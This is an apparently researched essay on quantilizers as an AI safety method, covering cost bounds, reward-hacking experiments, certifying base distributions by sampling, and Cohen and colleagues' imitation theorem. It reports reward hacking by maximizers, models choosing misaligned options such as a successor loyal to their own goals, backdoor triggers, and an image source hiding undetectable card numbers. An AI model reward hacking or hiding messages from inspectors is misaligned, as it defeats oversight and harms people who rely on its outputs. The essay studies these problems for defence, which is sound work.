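Of the measures that limit the loss, only the first two apply without a ceiling on benefits. Given the quantilizer's average reward of 0.624, only the first gives a useful guarantee, which is that average quality is at least 0.576. The actual average is 0.80. The absolute error gives a poor bound because the reward mostly underestimates quality, and this measure counts underestimates as harm.

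Net error is also the easiest of these to measure. A factory owner can learn it by comparing a year's expected value with the year's actual results. To learn H, she has to check the plans one at a time, so that plans that did better than expected don't hide those that did worse. Carey's reason for trusting the demonstrations, that a good teacher shows whatever she forgets to state, supports a limit on the net error too, because a teacher can do well overall while some of her habits do harm and others make up for it.

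### Butterfly effects

Taylor raised a version of this problem in her first post. Small choices can have large consequences much later, as when someone leaves home a minute late and never meets a future business partner. Most ordinary actions might then be either very good or very bad in the long run. The average would look harmless because the good and bad effects cancel out, but a quantilizer might keep most of the harm and lose the benefit.

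Defining hidden cost so that it can't be negative does not remove the problem. In that post, Taylor suggests measuring the cost of an action by how much worse it is than doing nothing, and counting it as zero if the action is better. By this definition, errors can only hurt. But suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 100. The net error is zero, but the average cost on Taylor's measure is 50. The problem is now with the second premise instead of the first, because ordinary behaviour no longer has a low average cost.

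How much a quantilizer would lose depends on whether the proxy utility is related to the distant consequences. If they are independent, the top tenth contains as many good actions as bad ones, and the quantilizer's expected hidden value is zero, the same as the base distribution's. In the worst case, every action in the top tenth comes from the bad half, and the expected loss is 100.

Taylor's worry is about a superintelligent agent that could predict which actions will turn out well, and would include distant consequences when estimating how many paperclips a plan will produce. Its top-ranked plans might contain a casual remark to a supplier that eventually diverts half the world's steel. An agent that scores plans only by next week's output has no reason to rank that remark highly. A short horizon would weaken the objection, but it would also rule out many tasks that people might want a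 powerful agent to do. Taylor asked whether designers could interfere with butterfly effects, and left the question open.

One reply is that people would notice if a quantilizer stopped producing some benefit, and could then switch it off and add the benefit to the score. This is reasonable for the apprentices, since their training would stop visibly and could resume later. But the reply does not cover benefits that nobody knew about, and butterfly effects are mostly of that kind.

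### Experiments with quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, describes an early experiment in which an agent moves between tiles on a small grid. One, two or four goal tiles give a true reward of 0.9. Another tile shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0, and empty tiles give 0.1. The score therefore overrates one tile and underrates none, which is the favourable kind of error. Over 100 runs of a million steps, ordinary reinforcement learning agents failed to overcome the false reward, while quantilizing helped.

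Quantilizing helps more when there are more good actions near the top of the ranking. Once it has found the tiles, a maximizer stays on the false one and gets 0. An agent that picks uniformly at random from the false tile and the goal tiles, and then stays there, gets 0.45 on average with one goal tile and 0.72 with four.

Carey's own experiments used human demonstrations and three harder tasks. He adapted the tasks from standard test environments by giving the agent a proxy in place of the true reward.

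| Task | Human runs | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | how far right the car is | reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | average forward lean | staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

In Video Pinball, the hidden part of the reward is a penalty that applies when the ball is between the two upper-right bumpers, where a player can keep it bouncing indefinitely. Because this penalty can only lower the score, Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks that meets Taylor's condition. In the other two, the proxy can overstate or understate the true reward by any amount.

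To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human runs by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to copy them. He trained the imitator to copy all the runs. For each task he also trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy. These agents scored well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

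Quantilizers did better than these maximizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers with larger q were not much better than the imitator in Hopper, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. He also describes q as ranging from 0.125 to 0.5, but the graph of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the only clear win over imitation came from a value outside the stated range.

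These results test the theorem only indirectly. The guarantee limits how much hidden harm a quantilizer can do, but it doesn't imply that the quantilizer will beat imitation in a particular game. As Carey points out, the trained networks also only approximate a quantilizer, because they learn from a sample of human runs and copy it imperfectly. At q = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't even raise the proxy score consistently, so the selection had little effect on how the network played.

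Quantilizing can work without a guarantee, as it did in Hopper. Forward lean correlated with good performance in the human runs, so copying the runs with the most lean meant copying better runs. Quantilizing succeeded because the proxy was informative in the range those runs covered, not because hidden harm was limited.

### Errors in both directions

Later experiments have mostly tested relatives of the quantilizer. One is best-of-n sampling, which a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends as simpler to run and almost as good. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which stronger selection on an imperfect reward must eventually make the true reward worse. It also introduces HedgeTune, a method for choosing how strongly to select, and reports that this method does significantly better than standard best-of-n. Unlike a worst-case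 bound, HedgeTune tries to find the point at which a particular proxy stops helping.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also gives a worst-case guarantee but describes the errors differently. It calls a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy. Such a proxy may overrate some actions and underrate others. The paper rejects the simpler assumption that the error stays below a fixed size everywhere, because in many realistic cases a proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some situations. The same objection applies to assuming an upper limit on hidden benefits.

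The correlation r between the proxy and the true reward can support a guarantee where a limit on net error can't. If the designer also fixes the mean and spread of the true reward under the base policy, r determines the average squared error of the best straight-line prediction of the true reward from the proxy. Squared errors are never negative, so a benefit on one action can't cancel a harm on another in this average.

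Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the resulting bound for any policy that takes only actions the base policy might take. Let m be the policy's average proxy score, measured in standard deviations above the base average. Let χ² be the average squared density ratio under the base policy, minus 1. The policy's expected true reward then exceeds the base policy's by at least

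r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

in standard deviations of the true reward. The first term is the improvement that the proxy predicts after allowing for its imperfect correlation. The second is the most that the unpredictable part of the reward can take away.

For a q-quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1, so the formula applies directly to the uniform case.

| q | m | Guaranteed improvement if r = 0.9 | Correlation needed to guarantee any improvement |
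|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.56 | above 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 0.29 | above 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.71 | −2.73 | above 0.985 |

A 0.5-quantilizer is therefore sure to improve on ordinary behaviour if the correlation is above one half, even though the errors run in both directions. A 0.01-quantilizer needs an almost perfect proxy for the same guarantee. The proof of the original cost bound still works under these conditions unless the error is measured by its net average.

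Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy in tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model trained on human feedback. In traffic control, for example, higher average speed went with shorter commutes. Optimizing the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than the base policy's. A penalty for departing from the base policy prevented this and still allowed the true reward to improve. In five environments, Liu and colleagues trained agents to do well under the worst reward function that had the assumed correlation with the proxy. These agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the penalty, and across a wide range of correlations they also had higher average rewards that varied less.

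## Whether the base distribution is safe

Every guarantee so far requires a limit on the average hidden cost, absolute error or squared error under the base distribution. In the original argument, this limit is premise 2, and nothing else restrains the adversary. Suppose the designer drops this premise and knows only that hidden costs are never negative. Any policy for the ten-plan factory must give at least one plan a probability of 0.1 or more. The adversary can assign that plan a cost of 10,000, which makes the expected loss at least 1,000, and can raise the cost without limit. Imitating ordinary actions doesn't help either, because nothing now implies that they are safe. An agent has a guarantee only if it does nothing and doing nothing is known to be worth zero.

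If the designer sets the limit on average hidden cost too low, strong selection magnifies her mistake. When the true average exceeds her limit by e, the worst expected cost of a q-quantilizer exceeds her calculation by e/q. An error of 0.001 therefore adds 0.01 to the worst expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer, but it adds 1 for a 0.001-quantilizer, which is the full range of scores in the uniform case.

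### What a safe base means

The theorem needs a base distribution whose average hidden cost is at most k in the situation where the agent acts. Proposals to use human behaviour, or a model of it, often run together three claims:

- People's actions do little hidden harm on average.
- A model trained to imitate people does little hidden harm on average.
- The model also does little hidden harm in the situations where the agent will use it.

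The claim about people is the most plausible, but rare, very harmful actions can dominate the average harm. Someone who watched a few hundred managers would probably never see the one in a million who sabotages the factory.

A model trained to predict people's behaviour can be unsafe even if that behaviour is safe. Training usually rewards the model for giving high probability to what people did. It penalizes the model heavily for ruling out something people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to things they never do. Suppose a model copies people perfectly 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces a harmful plan that no person would choose. The KL divergence of people's behaviour from the model is then only about 0.001, so the flaw would barely affect a test of predictive accuracy. If the harmful plans score highest, a 0.001-quantilizer picks only those plans. So k has to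 be measured under the model, even though people's own behaviour may have had no hidden cost.

A model can also match people in every situation it was tested in and act differently from them elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network was only sorting the photographs by brightness. An imitator could similarly learn to skip maintenance whenever the order book is full, because the managers it learned from had full order books only in months when the machines were new. Taylor and colleagues list robust imitation of people doing complex tasks as an open problem.

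### Certifying the base by sampling

The designer can check the model by drawing actions from it and looking for catastrophes. Suppose she draws n actions independently and finds none. If the true catastrophe rate were p, the probability of n clean draws would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

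This is a weak statement when n is small. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, tested a way of combining several models on 30 prompts and had no unsafe results. Their 95% interval for the unsafe rate still runs up to 12%. (The rule of 3/n gives 10%, because it leaves the whole 5% on one side.)

A q-quantilizer can multiply the base distribution's catastrophe rate by up to 1/q. To keep the quantilizer's risk below δ, the designer needs a base rate below qδ, and checking this takes about 3/(qδ) samples with no catastrophe.

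| q | Risk below 1% | Risk below 0.1% | Risk below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 300 million |
| 0.001 | 300,000 | 3 million | 3 billion |

These numbers assume a spotless record. A single catastrophe among the samples raises the requirement by more than half, to about 4.7/(qδ).

Drawing millions of samples is feasible for a small language model. To collect real examples of rare behaviours, *PosteriorBench* (2026) drew 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 prompts, a billion in total. But a program could label the behaviours it studied, such as using a profane word or a Chinese character. If a person needs five minutes to judge whether a plan is harmful, judging 3 million plans would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years.

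The designer can leave people fewer actions to judge by testing the quantilizer instead of the base. To certify a risk below 0.1%, she needs 3,000 clean actions from it. If she produces each action by drawing from the base until a draw lands in the top thousandth, each takes about 1,000 draws. She still needs 3 million draws in total, but people only have to judge 3,000 of them. This certificate covers one proxy utility, whereas a certificate for the base covers all of them. It also doesn't use the cost bound. A designer could test any agent this way, so a good result would be a reason to trust the agent tested, but not to prefer quantilizers.

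Extrapolation can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may give safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. They estimate how likely each query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They use this pattern to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, which assumes that the pattern continues. Their forecasts also address an increase in the number of queries, whereas a quantilizer changes which answer the model gives to each query.

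### From a catastrophe rate to a value of k

A low catastrophe rate doesn't by itself give a low k. The designer also needs to know how bad a catastrophe can be. If the worst possible harm is M and there are no smaller hidden costs, n clean samples limit k to about 3M/n. In the uniform case the best q is √(2k), so the amount of testing determines how strongly the agent may optimize. With M = 100:

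| Clean samples | Limit on k | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 3 million | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.986 |

Because of the square root, selecting ten times more strongly requires a hundred times as many samples. If the designer can't estimate M, no number of clean samples can establish a limit on k. For example, an action with a probability of one in ten million and a cost of 1 billion adds 100 to the average cost, yet 3 million samples would miss it about 74% of the time.

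### Harms that sampling misses

The calculation also assumes that actions judged clean are clean, but some harms appear only after the test. Plan 10 in the factory runs the machines without maintenance, and on the day of the test it looks like the best plan tried so far. Waiting a year before judging a plan clean would reveal the broken machines, but not lung damage that appears in workers after twenty years.

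Inspectors cannot see some other harms at all. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, one of three image sources hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture it made. The pictures looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. The researchers argue that such messages, like some security holes in long programs, can be provably impossible to detect by inspecting the output. If inspectors catch only a fraction d of catastrophes, n samples that pass inspection limit the catastrophe rate to about 3/(dn), so when d is 0.1 the designer needs ten times as many samples for the same bound. She would also need to know d, which she cannot measure for harms that nobody has noticed.

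A designer with a reliable test for hidden costs could use it to filter the agent's actions and would have less need for a quantilizer. If the test is only fairly reliable, filtering the base distribution leaves some harmful actions in it. Suppose 1% of actions are unsafe, and a filter stops 99% of those while passing every safe one. About one in 10,000 accepted actions would be unsafe, and a 0.001-quantilizer drawing from the accepted actions could pick unsafe ones 10% of the time.

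*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies this problem for best-of-n sampling with a learned safety filter that first rejects some responses. It gives conditions under which the probability of an unsafe choice approaches one even as the filter's false acceptances and the score's average error approach zero. Limiting how much selection can amplify rare responses gives a bound that does not depend on the number of responses generated. But such bounds, in the paper's words, "cannot repair contamination introduced by an imperfect safety constraint". The quantilizer's bound likewise limits how much selection magnifies harm in the base distribution but does not remove that harm.

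Finally, a sampled rate applies only to the kinds of situation that the designer sampled. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in a model, so that a particular phrase triggers harmful behaviour, 3 million tests that don't contain the phrase won't reveal it. Even without an attacker, an unfamiliar situation can trigger harmful behaviour that the tests missed, and training constrains a learned imitator least in such situations.

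### When the base is an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this last point for a very careful imitator. The paper considers an agent that must stay close, in KL divergence, to an imitator that models some trusted people. "Trusted" here means only that the people can be relied on to avoid the particular outcomes the designer fears. The paper shows that the agent can stay close to the imitator while being very far from the people.

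This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted people never sell the factory's machines, the imitator sells them one time in a thousand, and the agent behaves exactly like the imitator. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitator is about 0.001. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because the agent sometimes sells the machines and the people never do.

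The main theorem shows why a good imitator would leave such openings. The imitator is a Bayesian that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people choose. It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and shifts weight towards those that fit what the people did. It predicts their next action by taking a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of inference that no computer can run exactly.

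Take an event that has never happened, such as the factory receiving an order for a million tonnes of paperclips. For every hypothesis about the people, there is another that agrees with it until the order arrives and then predicts that they will pursue the highest possible score. The two hypotheses have made identical predictions, so past behaviour cannot favour one over the other, and their weights differ only because of their lengths. The second needs extra code to recognize the event, state the score and search for a high-scoring plan. If this takes L more bits, the second hypothesis has at least 2^−L times the weight of the first.

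Summed over all the hypotheses, the imitator's probability for the high-scoring plan must be at least 2^−L times a dedicated optimizer's. The optimizer's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most about L bits, however safely the people behaved. The proof also limits the density ratio of every sequence of actions to 2^L, so the argument applies to quantilizers too. If an agent quantilizes over complete plans with q at or below 2^−L, it could follow the optimizer's plan with certainty without exceeding its density-ratio cap of 1/q. By the optimality theorem, the quantilizer's expected proxy utility is then at least as high as that plan's.

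The cost bound remains true in this case, but premise 2 fails. Suppose L is 20 and the optimizer's plan does 1 million units of hidden harm. The imitator then does at least 1,000,000/2²⁰, or about 0.95, units of hidden harm on average, even if the people it learned from do none.

More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex, meaning that recognizing it takes more code. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of a new date is an unprecedented event, and some dates far in the future are very easy to describe. An agent with a fixed limit on total KL divergence can also imitate people until a simple unprecedented event occurs, then use all the permitted divergence at once.

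### How much the theorem proves

The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that such a policy would be dangerous, and they support this by arguing that the only way for a very capable agent to secure a maximal reward might be to take control of the reward. The bound is informative only if the event, the score and the target value are all simple to describe.

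The size of L matters most for quantilizers. A 0.001-quantilizer can make a plan at most 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, an increase of about 10 bits. Code that recognizes an event and searches for a high-scoring plan would presumably take more than 10 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a 0.001-quantilizer making a single decision would follow the optimizer's plan. It is more worrying for agents that can increase a plan's probability by more, including those that add a few bits on each of many decisions.

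For a language model, the cost of switching to an unwanted behaviour depends on what the model has learned, and Cohen and colleagues measured it in one case. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained an agent to write the teacher's lines, rewarding it according to how positive the student's replies were. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens, which are the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

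With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and once the transcript contained a few empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them. The agent therefore used most of its allowance at the start, and staying silent afterwards used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its allowance trying to make the same switch, with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's original teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the allowance made empty replies no less frequent for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent.

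Cohen and colleagues argue that real teachers are much less likely to stay silent than Mixtral's probabilities suggest. An allowance of 10 nats can multiply a probability by about 22,000, and they find it implausible that even one conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. This is a judgement about the training data, which they did not measure. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that happened to score well, whereas the theorem is about behaviours that are simple to describe because they maximize the score. The selection was also strong for quantilization, since a quantilizer that departs from its base by 10 nats has a q of about 1/22,000. Still, the experiment shows how a base model can turn one unlikely step into a lasting change of behaviour.

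This problem is separate from the failure of KL penalties under heavy-tailed errors, which can occur even if the base distribution is the trusted policy.

### More cautious imitators

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that is less likely to act when its hypotheses disagree. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. If three plausible hypotheses put the chance that a manager would sell the machines at 1%, 0.2% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help.

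If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. A quantilizer that caps each action at 1/q times the imitator's probability therefore also keeps it within 1/q times the people's probability, so its hidden cost is at most 1/q times theirs. In that case, the claim about the model follows from the claim about people. A low enough plausibility threshold keeps the true description in the set with any desired probability, provided it was among the imitator's initial hypotheses.

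The drawback is that the agent sometimes can't act and has to ask for help. These requests become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but the proof doesn't establish a time by which they stop. No one knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out a plausible hypothesis. The remedy was still theoretical when Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) presented the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

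Kalai and colleagues built on earlier work on copyright protection to develop consensus sampling, a practical method with a similar logic. It draws an answer from one of several models picked at random. If the designer believes that at least s of the models are safe, the method accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities. An answer that only one model would give is therefore unlikely to be accepted. After a set number of failed rounds, T, the method gives no answer. The risk is at most T times the average risk of the s safest models, and the designer doesn't need to know which models those are.

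In the test with hidden card numbers, one source in three was unsafe. The method gave no answer 37% of the time with one round, but always answered with four. A designer could use the method as the base distribution for a quantilizer, which would multiply the bound on risk by 1/q. With four rounds and q = 0.1, the risk would be at most 4 × 10 = 40 times that of the safest models.

Consensus sampling needs models that often assign similar probabilities to the same answer. Even harmless language models may rarely do so for long texts, and the method then abstains almost every time. It also can't correct a fault that all the models share, which is a serious limitation if they were all trained on the same web pages.

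### Pretrained language models as the base

A pretrained language model is the obvious candidate for a learned base distribution, because it learned mainly from human-written text and no one has yet trained it to maximize a reward. A designer could build a rough quantilizer today by sampling many answers from such a model and picking one at random from the best. Whether this is safe depends on how the model behaves before any further training.

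Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option, and told them to respond as an AI assistant. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. They varied the text about AI in the pretraining data and also wrote synthetic documents to match one group of scenarios.

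| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

These rates leave little room for safe optimization. A 0.1-quantilizer can multiply a probability by ten, so if the proxy utility favours the misaligned option, even the best model's 9% could become 90%. With ordinary web text, the agent could choose the misaligned option every time at any q of 0.45 or less. The proxy might well favour that option, since the scenarios are designed so that it would help with many different goals.

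However, the percentages don't show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary work. Each scenario offers two options, so a model that chose at random would score 50%, and few factory plans involve a choice about loyalty or shutdown. The models are also small, and the instruction to act as an AI assistant may lead them to draw on stories about AI. A designer who wants human behaviour as the base could ask the model to continue a record of what a careful manager did, but the results for AI assistants don't show how safe that base would be.

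Ordinary safety training doesn't ensure that the base distribution is safe. Two models were given identical further training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On the scenarios with matching documents, the model pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. A designer could use a model with more thorough safety training as the base, but its safety would then depend on the feedback used in training, and imperfect feedback was the reason for wanting a quantilizer.

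*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives some reason to think that unwanted behaviour is easy to reach in these models. It rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers in a narrow area, and they became misaligned more generally. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than examples of bad behaviour would, so the paper suggests that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In the terms of Cohen's theorem, L would be small for such a model. However, the experiments began with models that had already had further training, and the explanation is a hypothesis.

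### Whether a safe reference is easier to find than a complete goal

Defenders of quantilization can reply that the base only has to be easier to get right than a complete utility function. A designer can choose a base by pointing to behaviour that has turned out acceptably, which covers harms she has never thought of, whereas writing down everything she cares about would require her to think of every harm in advance. She may not even need to know k, because the agent does at most ten times as much hidden harm as people do, whatever their average is, and someone who finds people's harm negligible may be content with that.

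The reply works best for routine tasks with good records. A factory with ten years of daily plans can quantilize over those 3,650 plans without an imitator. Harms that appear within a few years have mostly had time to show up. But the record supports only a modest guarantee. The best tenth contains 365 plans, and if none of them led to a catastrophe, the designer can be 95% confident that such plans cause one on fewer than about 0.8% of days. A rate just under that limit would mean almost three catastrophes a year. Most factory owners would rule this out using what they know about paperclip machines, which is additional information about hidden costs.

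Tice and colleagues' results also give the defenders some support. Documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the training text but cut the rate of misaligned choices by a factor of five, while performance on standard tests fell by at most four percentage points. The researchers improved the base distribution with examples, without writing a utility function. However, they had to decide which behaviour counted as aligned in thousands of scenarios, which is part of the work of writing a complete utility function.

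The reply is weaker for tasks that no one has yet managed. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. There is no record of successful cures to sample from, so the designer has to rely on a model's predictions of what capable people would try in situations they have never faced. She can still easily name the reference, which is whatever a careful research team would do. But to apply the bound, she also needs a model that gives almost no probability to actions such a team would never take, and neither accurate prediction nor a clean set of samples establishes that a model does this.

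## How the guarantee weakens as selection gets stronger

Suppose that, as the designer hopes, only one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution is catastrophic. Confirming this by sampling would take about 3 million draws without a catastrophe. A quantilizer can still turn this rate into a large one, because the bound on its probability of catastrophe grows in proportion to 1/q.

| q | Worst chance of catastrophe per action |
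|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 or less | certain |

In the last row, catastrophic actions could make up the entire accepted fraction. The risk in the row above also adds up for an agent that acts often. Over 1,000 unrelated decisions, a 0.001-quantilizer could have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, compared with 0.1% for ordinary behaviour.

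The proxy utility grows more slowly than this risk. In the uniform case it can't exceed 1, but its growth is still slower when scores have no upper limit. Suppose scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 under the base distribution. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 + ln(1/q), so each tenfold cut in q adds only about 2.3 to the score while multiplying the worst-case cost by ten. With heavier tails, the average score of the accepted actions rises faster, but still more slowly than 1/q if the base distribution's average is finite. This is because the top fraction contributes q times its own average to the base distribution's average, and that contribution shrinks to zero as q does.

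### Success and catastrophe rise together

Many tasks either succeed or fail. Let s be the probability that an ordinary action succeeds and ε the probability that it causes a catastrophe, and suppose the proxy utility ranks every success above every failure. As long as q is at least s, the quantilizer keeps all the successful actions and succeeds with probability s/q. In the worst case it also keeps all the catastrophic ones, so the chance of catastrophe is ε/q, up to a maximum of 1. Both probabilities rise by the same factor, 1/q, so the ratio of success to catastrophe is still s to ε. Once q falls below s, success is certain, so lowering q further can raise the risk of catastrophe but can't make success more likely.

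How useful the guarantee is therefore depends on how often ordinary actions succeed. If the designer wants success half the time, she needs q = 2s. With ε at one in a million, the risk she has to accept is:

| Ordinary success rate s | q for success half the time | Worst chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1 in 200 |
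| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.00000002 | certain |

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution. If a robot is meant to make coffee and people steering it with a joystick succeed half the time, a 0.5-quantilizer over their behaviour could succeed every time and at most double the risk. Random motor commands would not work as a base, because almost none of them produce coffee. Making coffee reliably would require such a small q that the bound would be too loose to rule anything out.

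Someone could also get a success by taking ordinary actions until one works. On average, this takes 1/s attempts and causes ε/s catastrophes. A quantilizer with q = s succeeds at the first attempt, but its expected number of catastrophes can also be as high as ε/s. In the worst case, then, quantilizing saves time and effort but doesn't make each success any safer.

The odds can improve outside the worst case. If catastrophes are independent of the score, the quantilizer's risk stays at ε while its chance of success rises to s/q. If the proxy utility correctly counts every catastrophe as a failure, the risk at q = s is zero. A designer with evidence for either condition has a better reason to quantilize than the cost bound alone.

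A designer can't ask a quantilizer to succeed at a hard task and also restrict it to likely actions, because ordinary human behaviour is unlikely to succeed at such tasks. A reply to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* gives curing cancer and supervising the training of a superhuman AI as examples, in contrast to stacking blocks. MIRI's announcement mentions a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, that requires the agent to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. It is meant to gain more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost. This could make success more likely, but the designer would have to know which domain contains the danger.

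### An optimizer with a few bits

A forum contributor who writes as itaibn draws the harsher conclusion that a quantilizer is roughly a perfect optimizer that can only use strategies with a description of at most log₂(1/q) bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so n bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ options. A 0.001-quantilizer would correspond to an optimizer with about 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million quantilizer to one with about 20. The match is rough because it allows for a fixed number of extra bits, c.

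The argument assumes that the base distribution assigns a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ to a strategy with an n-bit description, so the best such strategy has a base probability of at least 2^−(n+c). A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) must pick this strategy or one that scores at least as well, so it does no worse than the n-bit optimizer.

To show that the optimizer also does no worse than the quantilizer, itaibn imagines a long numbered list of strategies that a computer has drawn from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such strategy almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. Its position can be stated in a few more than n bits, so an optimizer with that many bits can select this strategy or a better one.

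MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and generally found this unsatisfactory. The writer itaibn thinks quantilizers fail for the same reason.

This equivalence is about scores, and two agents with similar scores can do very different amounts of harm. Ten extra bits are a small correction to the length of a description, but they multiply the cost bound by about 1,000. The base distribution also matters more than the argument suggests. If it weights all programs by their length, a short program for something terrible gets a substantial probability, and neither the 10-bit optimizer nor the 0.001-quantilizer is safe. If the base distribution consists of plans that careful people would write, the matching optimizer can only say which of about 1,000 such plans to carry out. This is best-of-1,000 sampling, which has the same cap on the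 density ratio as a 0.001-quantilizer. (Someone would have to draw a fresh list for each decision, because with a fixed list the optimizer would choose the same plan every time.)

So a narrow channel is compatible with safety if everything that can pass through it is probably harmless. But counting bits still shows the problem with hard tasks. If ordinary actions succeed at a task one time in a million, the task needs about 20 bits of selection, which is also enough to pick out a catastrophe that happens one time in a million.

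The small number of bits is also a practical problem. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that quantilizing a generative model uses a lot of resources for little added optimization, and that a bigger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive. Quantilizing by sampling takes about 1,000 draws for 10 bits of selection and a million for 20. One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent, not to make generative models safer. The commenter had in mind cases where the training distribution really is safe and the designer doesn't have to filter very hard. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't cover hard tasks, which need more filtering.

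### When q is too large or too small

Even on a manageable task, the designer can miss the useful range of q. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this by plotting the proxy utility of actions against their hidden cost. In the favorable case, most actions are harmless and mediocre, some are harmless and good, and a very few have the highest scores and enormous costs. Quantilizing works if the accepted fraction consists mostly of the harmless good actions. If q is too large, most of the accepted actions are mediocre, and if it is too small, only the costly ones remain. In another plot, a high score always comes with a high cost, so no value of q helps. Armstrong concludes that the designer in that case has chosen a terrible proxy.

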